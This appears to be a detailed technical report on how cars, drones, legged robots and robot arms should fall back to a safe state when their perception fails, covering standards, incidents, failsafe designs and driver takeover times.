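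Under SAE J3016, which defines the levels of driving automation, responsibility for reaching the minimal risk condition depends on the level. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's driver assistance, a person constantly supervises the software and has to bring the car to safety. At Level 3 the software drives, but a person must be ready to take over. That person decides whether and how to reach the minimal risk condition, according to the table of roles in Simmons Wavelength's *Level of Driving Automation*. At Levels 4 and 5 the software has to reach it without help. A Level 3 car may still stop if nobody takes over, but J3016 does not rely on this. If a failure completely disables the driving software, a separate vehicle function can bring the car to a controlled stop, which ISO does not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre.

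### Where to stop

ISO distinguishes a straight stop, a stop in the lane and a stop on the shoulder. The vehicle could also drive on slowly to an exit or a car park.

| Manoeuvre | What the car has to perceive | Main risk to others |
|---|---|---|
| Straight stop | Obstacles directly ahead | On a bend, the car may leave its lane |
| Stop in the lane | Obstacles ahead and the lane's boundaries | Following traffic has to stop or go round |
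| Pull over to the shoulder | Also traffic beside and behind, and free space on the shoulder | A collision while changing lanes |
| Drive on slowly | Nearly everything that normal driving requires | Faster traffic behind, and anything the car overlooks on the way |

The right way to stop depends on the place and the fault. *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the vocabulary of the British standards body BSI, suggests the hard shoulder for a car on a highway with a minor sensor fault, and an immediate halt for a slow city shuttle with a damaged forward lidar. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) stresses that even the best available stop is not necessarily safe. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (2026) does not count a stop as a "minimal risk maneuver" if the vehicle makes it without analysing its surroundings, so a stop by a car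 with no working sensors would not qualify.

### The United Nations rules

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers Level 3 systems that drive a car on motorways and similar roads at up to 130 km/h. The system starts to bring the car to a stop if the driver does not respond to a takeover request, or immediately after a severe failure. It must then choose the stopping place that reduces risk the most under the circumstances, which can be the hard shoulder, the slowest lane or the car's own lane. It should brake at no more than 4 m/s², with exceptions such as severe failures, and switch on the hazard lights. After the stop, the car may not move off without manual input.

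A system may drive faster than 60 km/h only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre, but the regulation forbids a lane change when a failure prevents the system from making one safely. A sensor failure can therefore leave a fast car with no permitted option except to stop in its lane.

The regulation also determines how far behind itself the car has to detect traffic. If the sensors detect nobody in the next lane, the system must assume that a vehicle is approaching just beyond their range. Let v be the car's speed and Δv the speed difference between the two. The approaching driver should not have to brake harder than 3.7 m/s², so for a move towards a slower lane or the shoulder the required range is roughly

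range = 0.4·Δv + Δv²/(2 × 3.7) + 0.5·v

where 0.4 seconds is the driver's assumed reaction time and the last term is the gap that must remain. Suppose the car has slowed to 60 km/h on a motorway with a limit of 120 km/h. For a regular lane, the assumed vehicle travels at 150 km/h, and the car needs a range of about 100 m. For the hard shoulder it travels at 80 km/h, and about 15 m is enough. A car in the middle lane therefore needs much better rear sensing to reach the shoulder than a car already next to it.

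A UN forum approved a broader regulation for driverless vehicles on June 24, 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). On July 30, the United Nations (2026) gave the countries concerned six months to object to the draft, provisionally numbered 185. It will take effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

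The new regulation requires vehicles to reach a "mitigated risk condition" in certain situations but does not specify how or where, according to a summary of proposed guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*. The guidance gives stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the highway and driving to the nearest parking spot as examples. A manufacturer will thus have considerable freedom to decide what counts as a good enough stop, and will have to defend that decision in its safety case, the documented argument that the vehicle is safe.

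### A comparison on a motorway

Suppose a car is driving at 25 m/s in the lane next to the hard shoulder when its long-range sensors fail. It can still detect obstacles up to 40 m ahead, as well as vehicles beside and behind it. If it needs 1 second to react and can brake at 6 m/s² in an emergency, it can stop within 40 m from speeds up to 16.7 m/s (60 km/h). The car brakes at 4 m/s² and slows to that speed in 2.1 seconds, over a distance of 43 m.

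To stop in its lane, the car keeps braking. To reach the shoulder, it holds the lower speed until it has moved over. UN Regulation 157 normally requires a 3-second wait before a lane change procedure begins. The car might then signal for 3 seconds and take 4 seconds to move sideways, which is slow enough to stay within the regulation's comfort limit.

| | Stop in the lane | Pull over to the shoulder |
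|---|---|---|
| Time until standstill | 6.3 s | 14.2 s |
| Distance until standstill | 78 m | 211 m |
| Distance driven too fast for a 40 m range | 43 m | 43 m |
| Time stationary in a live lane | Until help arrives | None |

To reach the shoulder, the car must drive 133 m farther with impaired sensors, but on that stretch it is slow enough to stop for anything its remaining sensors detect.

Now suppose that help takes 30 minutes and that 120 vehicles an hour use the lane late at night. Sixty drivers then have to notice the stationary car. If each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of hitting it, the probability of a collision is about 0.6 percent. If the shoulder is ten times as safe, that probability falls to 0.06 percent there. Pulling over is then the better choice unless driving the extra 133 m causes an equally serious collision more than once in about 185 attempts. If help arrives within 5 minutes,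 the break-even point is about once in 1,100 attempts.

These rates are assumptions, and in dense traffic a queue soon forms, so most drivers no longer approach at full speed. But the example shows that the safer place to stop depends heavily on what the car can still perceive. If the failure had left it unable to detect anything ahead, stopping in the lane would be safer. With one broken-down vehicle on every 10 km of shoulder, a car that uses about 100 m of shoulder to stop would hit a broken-down vehicle in about 1 percent of attempts.

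Driving on to an exit 3 km away would take three minutes at 16.7 m/s and cover more than twenty times the extra distance. Driving on makes sense mainly where there is no shoulder, as in many tunnels, and the remaining sensors are good enough for ordinary driving at low speed. Kröger and Brettin call this "limping" and find that existing rules barely cover vehicles with a partial failure.

They also cite work that judges a minimal risk condition by how often vehicles resort to it, how quickly someone resolves it, and how dangerous the stopping place is. False alarms therefore matter a great deal. If 1,000 cars each drive 10 hours a day and stop needlessly once every 1,000 hours, they make 10 needless stops a day. If each stop were as dangerous as the one in the live lane, these stops would cause a collision about every 17 days.

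### Two fatal stops on freeways

*Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) reports that two Tesla drivers died in October 2025 after their cars stopped in live freeway lanes and were hit by other vehicles. On October 6, a truck hit a Model 3 in the centre lane of Interstate 4 in Florida. On October 31, shortly after 3 a.m., a pickup truck ran into the back of another Model 3 on the Loop 202 freeway in Mesa, Arizona.

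The news site Electrek later connected the crashes to driver assistance by matching them to reports that Tesla had filed with NHTSA. Electrek's *Tesla driver who died when his car stopped on highway* reports that the Florida filing lists the system as "Verified Engaged" and the car's speed as 0 mph. Tesla blacked out the crash description and software version in both filings and did not respond to a request for comment for Gizmodo's *Another Tesla on Autopilot Stopped on Freeway, Driver Died*.

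Nobody outside Tesla can therefore tell why the cars stopped. The software may have braked for an obstacle that did not exist or, as Electrek acknowledges, it may have been holding the car after the driver fell ill. The software may also have stopped the car deliberately because its perception had degraded, but there is no evidence for this. Both cars had Level 2 systems, so the driver was responsible for reaching a safe place. Whatever the cause, the crashes are evidence that standing in a live lane is dangerous.

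A car that stops because its perception has failed relies on the drivers and driving software behind it to detect it and avoid it. An NTSB account of a crash on Interstate 95 shows why this is a weak safeguard. One driver swerved round a Hyundai that was stationary in the left lane. Moments later, a Ford using hands-free driver assistance hit the Hyundai at 72.4 mph, and two people died. Neither the Ford's driver nor its software had braked.

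### Blocking ambulances and fire engines

On city streets, rear-end collisions are usually less severe, but a stationary car can block an ambulance. NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars on July 8 about "a clear pattern" of interference with police and other first responders. Cars had driven into emergency scenes, as the Zoox robotaxi did in the smoke, and had blocked ambulances and firefighters. The agency called this a functional insufficiency, rejected the excuse that such scenes are rare, and said it would meet with developers by the end of the month to hear their solutions. The letter gives no counts and does not distinguish cars that stopped as a fallback from cars that were in the way for other reasons.

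*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez et al., 2026) describes cases in which stopped driverless cars obstructed other vehicles. In Austin in 2026, a driverless car stopped in the road near a shooting in which three people died, obstructing an emergency medical vehicle until responders steered the car away by hand. In San Francisco in 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at the same time and blocked narrow streets in North Beach. A fallback that is tolerable for one car can block traffic across a neighbourhood when a common-cause failure triggers it in a whole fleet. Pulling over does not always keep the road clear either. During severe weather in Austin in 2024, several driverless cars pulled over as intended but partly blocked traffic, including on a ramp.

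The list also includes the October 2023 accident in San Francisco, in which a Cruise robotaxi hit a pedestrian whom another car had struck first. The robotaxi then pulled over without detecting that she was underneath it, and dragged her.

Tandon and colleagues selected cases in which something had gone wrong, using news reports, hearings and court records. The cases show that stopping can cause harm, but not how often it does, and nobody reports the collisions that uneventful stops prevented.

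### Should stopping be the default?

One argument for stopping a car when its perception fails is that braking in the lane requires less perception than any other manoeuvre except the straight stop. A stationary car also cannot run into anyone, and engineers can test braking far more thoroughly than a search for a parking place in unfamiliar traffic. The Cruise accident supports stopping, because the robotaxi would have done less harm if it had stayed where it was.

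Tandon and colleagues reply that stopping reduces the car's uncertainty by passing the problem to other people. They want vehicles to understand police gestures and spoken instructions, and to accept guidance from remote staff. This would help a car with working sensors that has stopped because it does not understand the scene, but it would do little for a car whose cameras are blinded, since that car could not recognise gestures either.

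The Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) objects that if the minimal risk condition is whatever stop a system can make, then a system that can only stop in its lane always achieves it, however poor its design. Any Level 3 car that stops when its driver fails to respond would then qualify as Level 4. The Center proposes separating the condition a system can attain from the condition people should expect of it, which is a stop outside the active lanes unless the road or a mechanical failure makes this impossible.

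If a collision with a deer destroys a car's sensors and it can no longer tell whether the way to the shoulder is clear, under this proposal it should still stop in its lane. That is the best it can do, but the driving system has failed to meet the expectation. A broken driveshaft in heavy traffic would not count as a failure of the driving system, because no driving system could have reached the shoulder. The proposal's author concedes that, in practice, it is hard to say whether a part such as a brake actuator belongs to the driving system or to the rest of the vehicle.

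This is a better rule than either "always stop" or "always clear the lane". It never requires a car to move when it can't perceive its surroundings, and it gives developers a reason to install backup sensors that keep working when the main ones fail, so that the car can usually reach the shoulder. A city robotaxi should also be expected to avoid blocking fire stations, ramps and ambulances, since a place outside the traffic lanes can still be a bad place to stop.

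To check whether developers meet such an expectation, regulators would need to know where each vehicle stopped and for how long. The new UN regulation may not give them this information. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out in April 2026 that the draft did not define an unsafe place or require a report when a vehicle reached the mitigated risk condition in one.

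## Fallbacks for drones, legged robots and robot arms

A stopped car stays where it is even if every sensor has failed, but a drone in the air drifts, a two-legged robot has to keep balancing, and an arm may be holding something it can't safely let go of. Designers of drones, legged robots and arms have to work out which states the machine can hold without its cameras, lidar or satellite positioning, and for how long.

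| Robot | States it can hold | Time available | Sensing still needed | Worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone with rotors | Level flight at a steady height, but not over a fixed spot | Seconds near obstacles, and never longer than the battery lasts | Tilt and height | It comes down on someone |
| Legged robot | Standing, or lying down | Standing: until the battery runs low or something upsets its balance. Lying: no limit | Joint angles, tilt and foot contact while standing, none while lying | It falls on someone or down a staircase |
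| Robot arm | Almost any posture, with its brakes on | No limit, unless the load or a trapped person sets one | Joint angles, and force for putting a load down | It keeps crushing a trapped person |

### How fast a drone drifts

To hover over a fixed spot, a drone needs a position estimate, because it has to correct for every push from the wind. Satellite positioning or a downward-facing camera usually supplies the measurements. If both fail, the software can still add up the accelerometer's readings once to get velocity and a second time to get position. A constant accelerometer error b then grows into a position error of

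error = ½·b·t²

With b = 0.05 m/s², the error is 2.5 m after 10 seconds and 22.5 m after 30 seconds. By then the drone may be moving at 1.5 m/s while its software computes a speed of zero. It could hit a wall 5 m away after about 14 seconds. An error of 0.3 degrees in the estimated tilt has the same effect, because part of gravity then looks like sideways acceleration.

Height and tilt are easier to maintain. A barometer measures height, and gravity provides a lasting reference for tilt. The drone can therefore stay level at roughly the same height until its battery runs low, but it can't stay in the same place.

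### What an autopilot does when it loses its position

*Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* describes the fallbacks of PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. PX4 treats the position estimate as invalid if no sensor has supplied usable velocity or horizontal position data for a set time. On a hovering drone, it also treats the estimate as invalid if the estimated horizontal error exceeds a limit. The table lists PX4's main fallbacks from mildest to most severe.

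| Action | When PX4 uses it | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | For a few seconds after most alarms, so that a pilot can step in | Without a valid position, the drone cannot hold |
| Return home | Position lost in autonomous flight, but a global position and a home position are still available | A wrong position sends it the wrong way |
| Land | No usable global position, but a local position estimate remains | It lands on whatever is below |
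| Descend | No position estimate at all | Wind carries it sideways |
| Stop the motors | A pilot uses the kill switch, or the operator has enabled automatic termination | It falls, unless it has a parachute |

A drone that has just lost satellite positioning often has no valid global position, so it usually descends near where it was instead of returning. If it descends from 30 m at 1.5 m/s without a position estimate, the descent takes 20 seconds, and a steady wind of 5 m/s could carry it up to 100 m. In the newest version of PX4, operators of unpiloted drones with a parachute can replace this descent with termination. A fixed-wing drone can't hover, so it circles at a constant bank angle for a set time in case its position estimate recovers, then descends.

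One failure can also disable the protection against another. PX4 can send a drone home when its remaining flight time drops to the time it needs to return. This check never triggers without a global position, and PX4 gives no warning that it is inactive. The drone then has only a fixed battery-level alarm, which does not account for the distance home.

ArduPilot, another open-source autopilot, has a similar alarm, described in *EKF Failsafe*. Its position estimator compares data from several sensors, using innovation tests and other checks, and scores compass, position and velocity from 0 (trustworthy) to 1 (untrustworthy). If two of the three scores stay above a threshold for one second in autonomous flight, the drone lands by default. The drone may land needlessly during a sharp manoeuvre if the threshold is 0.6, and may fly farther off course before landing if it is between 0.8 and 1.

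ArduPilot also ignores satellite positions that differ too much from the estimator's prediction, but after about seven seconds of disagreement it usually resets the estimate to the satellite position. This is the right correction if the inertial estimate has drifted. But if interference has shifted the satellite position 50 m to the east, a drone holding its position will then fly 50 m west, unless the alarm has already made it land.

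ArduPilot can also try to fly a drone home without satellite positioning. According to ArduPilot's *Dead Reckoning Failsafe*, the drone carries on normally for 7 to 10 seconds after losing the signal and then turns for home. If it has not arrived within a set time, it lands. With the accelerometer error from the example, a 30-second flight home at 5 m/s would cover 150 m and end 22.5 m off target. ArduPilot tells testers to take over by hand if the drone drifts too far, but this only works while a pilot can see the drone.

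Both autopilots avoid changing their response every time the signal drops out or returns. In ArduPilot, a drone that has started flying home keeps going even if the signal returns. After a satellite receiver fault, PX4 resumes the mission if the fault clears during the initial hold, but not once a return or landing has begun.

### Choosing where to land

PX4's landing mode brings the drone down at its current position, whatever is below it. Using the camera to search for a better place may not help if the camera caused the alarm.

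The drone can instead choose a landing place while its camera still works, as in the fallback-safe planning of Sinha and colleagues. Drift then limits how far away that place can be. If the drone aims for the centre of a field 30 m across, it can tolerate an error of 15 m. With an accelerometer error of 0.05 m/s², it has about 24 seconds to land after the camera fails. Descending from 30 m takes 20 seconds, which leaves 4 seconds of level flight, or 20 m at 5 m/s. From 15 m, the descent takes only 10 seconds, so the drone can reach a field 70 m away. A designer can therefore extend the drone's reach by making it fly lower or descend faster, or by adding a second sensor that measures ground speed.

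### Why a legged robot needs power to stop

Cutting the power is the standard way to stop a factory machine, but it makes a standing humanoid collapse. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "fail-passive gap" because safety standards for machinery assume that a machine without power is harmless.

Losing a camera doesn't usually make a legged robot fall immediately, because balance relies mainly on faster sensors inside the body. According to *Advances, challenges, and opportunities for legged robots* (2026), the walking controller typically runs 50 to 200 times a second and uses joint positions, joint forces and inertial data, with terrain perception as an additional input. Scene understanding and planning run fewer than 30 times a second. A legged robot that loses its camera on flat ground can therefore usually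 stop and stand.

How quickly a two-legged robot can stop depends on where it is in its stride. It can slow down quickly with both feet on the ground, but with one foot in the air, it first has to put that foot down where it can catch its balance. Stopping too abruptly can itself make the robot fall.

Ding and colleagues measured stopping times on a Unitree G1 humanoid that carried small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 m cell. They cut its connection to the safety controller in four ways, three times each. In all 12 trials, the robot came to a balanced standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. Its balance software and body sensors were working throughout.

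Even 1.3 seconds is long when people are nearby. ISO 13855, the standard for placing light curtains and similar safeguards, uses a walking speed of 1.6 m/s. At that speed a person covers about 2.1 m in 1.3 seconds, more than the shorter side of the cell. The required distance is larger if the robot is walking towards the person.

A legged robot can stay standing only while its balance software, motors and battery work. If it may have to wait for help, it should get closer to the ground. A four-legged robot can lower its body to the floor and then switch off. A humanoid can crouch to make a later fall less violent. Reducing the drop from 0.7 m to 0.35 m lowers the impact speed from about 3.7 m/s to 2.6 m/s and halves the energy. If the humanoid can sit or kneel in a stable position, it can switch off too. These movements need clear, level floor, so a robot that loses its camera on a staircase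 may have to stay standing.

### Predicting whether a stop will succeed

Some stops end in a fall, so it helps to know in advance which ones will. In *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a network to predict whether a G1 could stop safely as it picked up an object from a conveyor cart, carried it and put it down. They recorded the robot's states during the task, reproduced them in a simulator and started the stopping program from each one. The program brings the robot to a standing posture with its arms in a default position. They labelled a state safe if the robot reached that posture without falling, colliding or exceeding a joint limit.

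Most of the danger came when the robot was picking up or putting down the object, rather than walking, because the stopping program moved the arms without accounting for the surroundings, and they hit something. A better monitor can warn of this, but a stopping program that withdraws the arms along the path they came in on might prevent much of the problem.

In simulation, the monitor recognised about 94 percent of both safe and unsafe states at a middle threshold. At the most cautious threshold tested, it recognised 99.4 percent of the unsafe states but only 62 percent of the safe ones. On five new runs recorded with the real robot, it recognised 94.1 percent of the unsafe states and 70 percent of the safe ones, so a robot that stopped at every warning would often stop unnecessarily.

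The monitor also did worse on a grippier simulated floor, where it recognized 74.7 percent of unsafe states, down from 88.8 percent. The robot's feet normally slip a little when it brakes. If they grip instead, the robot can tip over the edge of its feet.

Sun and colleagues argue that recognising more than 99 percent of unsafe states satisfies SIL 2, a level of reliability defined in industrial safety standards. This does not follow, because the 99 percent comes from simulation and SIL 2 applies to the whole chain from sensor to motor, including hardware faults. Ding and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the monitor, write that a learned monitor does not by itself provide the evidence needed for certification. The robot located itself with three cameras, so an error in its estimated position could probably make the monitor wrong about whether the arms had room to move.

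A legged robot that is unlikely to stop upright can fall deliberately instead. *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value* (2026) combines two estimates of whether a G1 humanoid can still stop upright. If it probably can't, the robot switches to a fall in which its joints resist the motion. In simulation, the robot stopped successfully from 96.4 percent of 179,650 starting states taken from motion-capture recordings, all outside its training data. That share would change with the mix of movements, since a fast run is harder to stop than a slow walk.

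### Falling with less damage

*Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025) compared several ways for a G1 humanoid to fall. Switching off all motor torque produced the highest accelerations and joint forces, with impact peaks above 400 N, and actively controlling the fall reduced them.

Copying how people fall is only a partial solution for humanoid robots. People protect the head first and may sacrifice an arm, but their tissue absorbs shocks and heals. *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that a metal robot does neither, and that one broken wrist or knee can put it out of service. The paper therefore let simulated robots try many ways of falling and rewarded those that caused less damage. *SafeFall* (2025) also accounts for which parts are fragile.

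These methods are designed to protect the robot, and a fall that doesn't damage its knees can still injure a bystander. A robot 1.3 m tall can hit anyone within about 1.3 m. Where people work close by, keeping them out of that area matters more than controlling how the robot falls.

### Walking without vision

A legged robot that loses its camera in a doorway or on a ramp may need to move before it can rest. It can walk blind, using only its joint and inertial sensors. *SleepWalking* (2026) explains how developers train a controller to do this. In simulation, a "teacher" with access to the true terrain learns to walk, and a "student" learns to match it using only a history of joint and inertial measurements. These measurements give clues about the terrain. If a foot meets the ground earlier than expected, for example, the ground there is probably higher. Other developers trained a two-legged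 robot on randomised simulated stairs, and it then climbed real ones without seeing them.

A blind robot learns about an obstacle only by touching it. *CAP* (2026) notes that blind controllers cannot anticipate gaps, high steps or hurdles. Blind walking is therefore most useful for retracing ground the robot has just crossed, and least useful near an open edge.

Developers have tried several ways of moving from sighted to blind walking. *VB-Com* (2025) trains two controllers for a humanoid and switches to the blind one when faulty perception disrupts its walking, for instance after it steps into a gap it did not see. The switch is similar to Simplex, except that both controllers are learned. *PROOF* (2026) also switches to a fallback when it gets out-of-distribution input. Such a switch discards all camera input, even if only part of the image is bad. *CAP* avoids this by running both pathways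 continuously and blending them, so that the robot relies less on vision as the images get worse.

*KiVi* (2025) keeps body sensing and vision separate inside one controller. With its camera completely covered, the robot continued with cautious, stable steps. A version without the separation sometimes pitched abruptly, evidently because bad images had affected its sense of its own movement. These demonstrations don't show how often a robot falls after losing its camera.

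### A standard for robots that balance

ISO is writing ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots that need active control to stay upright. Comments on a working draft closed on June 21, 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1* (2025) from ISS, the Serbian standards body. By June 2026 the draft had reached the next stage, and ISO listed it as under committee review. *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built*, by Novanta, a supplier in the working group, describes a three-year timeline that began in July 2025, which would put publication around mid-2028.

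The draft covers two-legged, four-legged and self-balancing wheeled robots in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not apply to robots in homes, and a planned second part will cover using the robots in particular applications. Stability still has no agreed measure. According to The Robot Report, a study group has called for stability metrics, test methods and standards for how humanoids should respond to a fall.

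### Three ways to stop a robot arm

An arm bolted to the floor can't fall over, so its designer has more choice. The machinery standard EN 60204-1 defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors at once, and the brakes or friction stop the arm.
- Category 1 brings the arm to a controlled stop under power and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings the arm to a controlled stop and keeps the power on.

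Category 0 depends on the fewest working parts. In a Siemens example that Ding and colleagues cite, two monitored switches cut the power, with a calculated rate of about one dangerous failure per 690 million hours. Category 1 gives the arm time to slow down along its planned path. Category 2 keeps the motors powered so the arm can hold a load and move again quickly, but the motors could also move it unexpectedly. Designers therefore add a safety function that cuts the power if the arm moves. The 2025 edition of the US standard for industrial robots calls this a "monitored standstill", according to ANSI.

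Ding and colleagues compare their humanoid's stop to category 1, but only tentatively, because they have not established whether the robot ever removes power. While the robot stands and balances under power, its behavior is closer to category 2.

### When stopping an arm does harm

Suppose an arm is holding a heavy part overhead when its camera fails. If a category 0 stop also cuts power to the gripper, an electromagnetic gripper drops the part, while a spring-closed gripper keeps hold of it. The arm may also sag before its brakes engage, by up to 5 cm if they take 0.1 seconds. That hardly matters in open space, but it can crush a hand underneath.

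A robot arm carrying a pan of hot soup should brake more gently to avoid spilling it. If the arm is moving at 1 m/s and brakes at 5 m/s², it stops within 10 cm, but the surface of the soup tilts by about 27 degrees. Braking at 1 m/s² reduces the tilt to 6 degrees but increases the stopping distance to 50 cm. If the pan is full of hot oil and over a flame, holding still is also dangerous because the oil keeps heating.

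If the arm has pinned someone against a table, holding its position is a bad response because it keeps pressing on them. Suppose the contact acts like a spring with a stiffness of 20 N per millimetre and the arm has pressed 5 mm into it. The person feels 100 N for as long as the arm stays there, whether the motors or the brakes hold it. Backing off by 5 mm removes the force. An arm with force sensors can do this without a camera by moving in the direction that lowers the force. If the arm has lost power, someone has to release the brakes, and the arm may then sag onto the person.

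Two arms holding one object have to stop together. If they move sideways at 0.2 m/s and one stops 0.1 seconds before the other, the distance between their hands changes by 2 cm. Depending on the direction, they squeeze the object or drop it. An alarm on either arm should therefore trigger the same slowdown on both.

### Putting a load down without the camera

A robot arm with a failed camera can often still put its load down, in steps like these:

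1. Slow down gently and keep the load level.
2. Check the force readings for contact with a person and for the weight of the load.
3. Move back along a path that the arm has just travelled, to a place it has already used.
4. Lower the load slowly until the force sensor registers support from below.
5. Open the gripper, check that the weight is gone, and withdraw upwards.

This works because the sensors measure different things. Joint encoders measure the hand's position relative to the arm's base, so the arm can return to a recorded spot without seeing it. *Physical AI* notes that an image can reveal an object's shape without making clear how heavy it is or whether it is touching something. Force and touch sensors supply part of that information. They also help confirm the grasp, since a gripper can close without securing the cup.

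The recorded spot has to be reliable, though. If the camera began to fail two seconds before the alarm, any position it supplied in those two seconds may be wrong. The place where the arm picked up the load is a better choice, because the arm has been there. But that place is useless if the load came from a moving conveyor, or if the arm stands on a mobile base that has since moved.

People may also have moved since the last good image. At the 1.6 m/s that ISO 13855 assumes, someone who was 3 m away could be beside the arm within two seconds. If the arm returns along the same path, it will avoid the furniture but could hit a person who has stepped into the path. Before moving, the arm needs another sensor, such as a light curtain, to confirm that the area is empty. Otherwise it has to move slowly enough, and with little enough force, that a collision would not injure anyone. If it can do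 neither, it should hold the load where it is, provided that nobody is trapped and the load can wait.

Setting the load down can also make the task harder to resume. Kim and colleagues count unrecoverable task states among the safety failures of robot arms, along with injury and damage. An arm that puts down a half-assembled part may lose its record of which screws it has tightened. If it resumes from the wrong step, the part could fail in use. The arm should therefore record which steps it had finished before the alarm and mark the part for inspection.

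## Handing over to a driver or a remote operator

When a robot can't resolve a problem, it can ask a person for help. Cars do this in three ways, which differ in who controls the car's motion.

| Arrangement | What the person does | Who controls the motion |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover request | Resumes driving from inside the car | The software until the driver takes over, then the driver |
| Remote assistance | Answers a question or suggests a path | The software throughout |
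| Remote driving | Steers, accelerates and brakes over a data connection | The remote person |

The first row describes a Level 3 car. In a Level 2 car, the driver is always responsible but may not realise it. According to NHTSA, the drivers in the nine Tesla crashes in poor visibility may not have known they had to intervene.

People also confuse remote guidance with remote driving. Quartz reported that a Zoox employee "took remote control" of the robotaxi in the smoke and backed it out, but Zoox says its staff only give guidance and cannot drive its vehicles.

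### From the request to the first input

After a takeover request, the driver has to notice the signal, look at the road, understand the situation, choose a response, and put their hands and feet back on the controls. Takeover time usually runs from the request to the driver's first deliberate input. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2025), a review of 100 articles, counts an input as deliberate when the steering wheel turns by more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal moves by more than 10 percent.

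*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) is the largest collection of measured takeover times, with 520 averages from 129 studies and 4,556 participants. The averages had a mean of 2.72 seconds, a standard deviation of 1.45 seconds and a range of 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. The longest came from an experiment with a 60-second countdown, which gave drivers little reason to hurry.

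These figures describe how averages differ between experiments. Martens and Zhang (2020) point out in *Transition from automated to manual driving* that individual drivers could have taken much longer, and that collisions are outliers in the distribution.

Comparisons within the same experiment show what changes the time:

- Holding a phone or other device added 1.33 seconds.
- Having the eyes closed before the request added 1.19 seconds.
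- A sound or vibration saved 1.41 seconds compared with a purely visual signal.
- Drivers were 1.00 second faster the second time they took over.

The last result is a reason to distrust laboratory times. In the simulator trial in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025), each participant took over nine times, and every request came 30 to 60 seconds after the automation started, whereas a commuter might go months without one. Only 5 of the 129 studies used a real car, so the true times for a rare, unexpected failure are probably longer.

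### Ten seconds under UN Regulation 157

The United Nations rules for Level 3 cars give the driver at least 10 seconds to respond to a request to take over before the car begins its minimal risk manoeuvre, except after a severe failure. A single sensor failure does not count as severe unless something else also affects safe operation. A car with one blind camera may therefore have to drive itself for another 10 seconds, in which it covers 361 m at the maximum speed of 130 km/h. The regulation also makes the car switch off films and other distractions on its built-in displays as soon as the request starts, but the car can't switch off the driver's phone.

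Ten seconds is enough for most drivers to touch the controls. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues cite, older drivers who had been reading needed 4.33 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. If their times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow responses, about 8 percent would need more than 7 seconds, a common limit in experiments, and about 1 percent would need more than 10.

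But the first input is only the start of driving. Liang and colleagues divide the time that a driver needs into two parts:

time budget = takeover time + buffer

The buffer gives the driver time to steady the car and deal with whatever prompted the takeover request. One reviewed study found that a buffer of at least 4 seconds was necessary to keep collisions below its chosen rate. If 10 seconds are available in total, that leaves 6 for the takeover itself, and about 16 percent of the older drivers who had been reading would take longer than that.

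In most experiments, the driver must take over before the car reaches an obstacle. Under the UN regulation, the car stops itself if the driver doesn't take over in time, so a slow response does not necessarily lead to a crash. The regulation works only if the software can still drive safely until the driver takes over or the car stops.

In the experiments that Liang and colleagues review, the recommended time budget ranges from 5 to 15 seconds, and the results get worse again when the budget is longer than necessary. If a request comes well before the problem is visible, the driver may take it for a false alarm and ignore it.

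### Driving after the takeover

A driver can take over quickly but still do it badly, for example by braking too hard or swerving. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) cites experiments in which drivers who knew more about the surrounding traffic did not take over more safely. Stress and mental load were better predictors of takeover safety. A display that shows the driver every nearby vehicle might therefore help less than its designers expect.

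In *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, Wang and Zhou (2026) collected 16,446 takeovers on real roads by 364 drivers of Level 2 cars. They reviewed 6,206 of these in which the car was only staying in its lane or following another vehicle. When drivers braked or steered, they began before the assistance switched off in 65.6 percent of cases. Many of these drivers had noticed a problem themselves, so there was no request from which to measure a takeover time.

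Wang and Zhou measured the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) in 2,031 cases where the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5 percent of these cases, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When the driver braked, the average time to collision was shortest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off.

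The drivers did not necessarily make things worse. A gap that is closing at the switch will keep closing until the brakes take effect, and nobody knows what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. But the car is often in more danger just after the switch than before it, so emergency braking should stay on during those seconds. These drivers were supposed to be watching the road, so someone who had been reading in a Level 3 car would probably do worse.

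### Why perception failure is a hard case

In the earlier example, the car travels at 25 m/s and its monitor has 1.6 seconds to report an unseen obstacle 100 m ahead. If the monitor uses all of that time and the car then asks the driver to take over, the obstacle is 60 m away and the car will reach it in 2.4 seconds. The average takeover time was 2.25 seconds in the urgent situations that Zhang and colleagues collected, so an average driver would touch the controls 0.15 seconds before impact. The car therefore has to brake by itself, even if it also asks the driver to take over.

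The driver also has to find out what is wrong. In six simulator experiments that Zhang and colleagues discuss, the hazard was always two crashed vehicles blocking the lane. But after a perception failure, the car may detect only that its camera and radar readings conflict, so it can't show the driver where to look.

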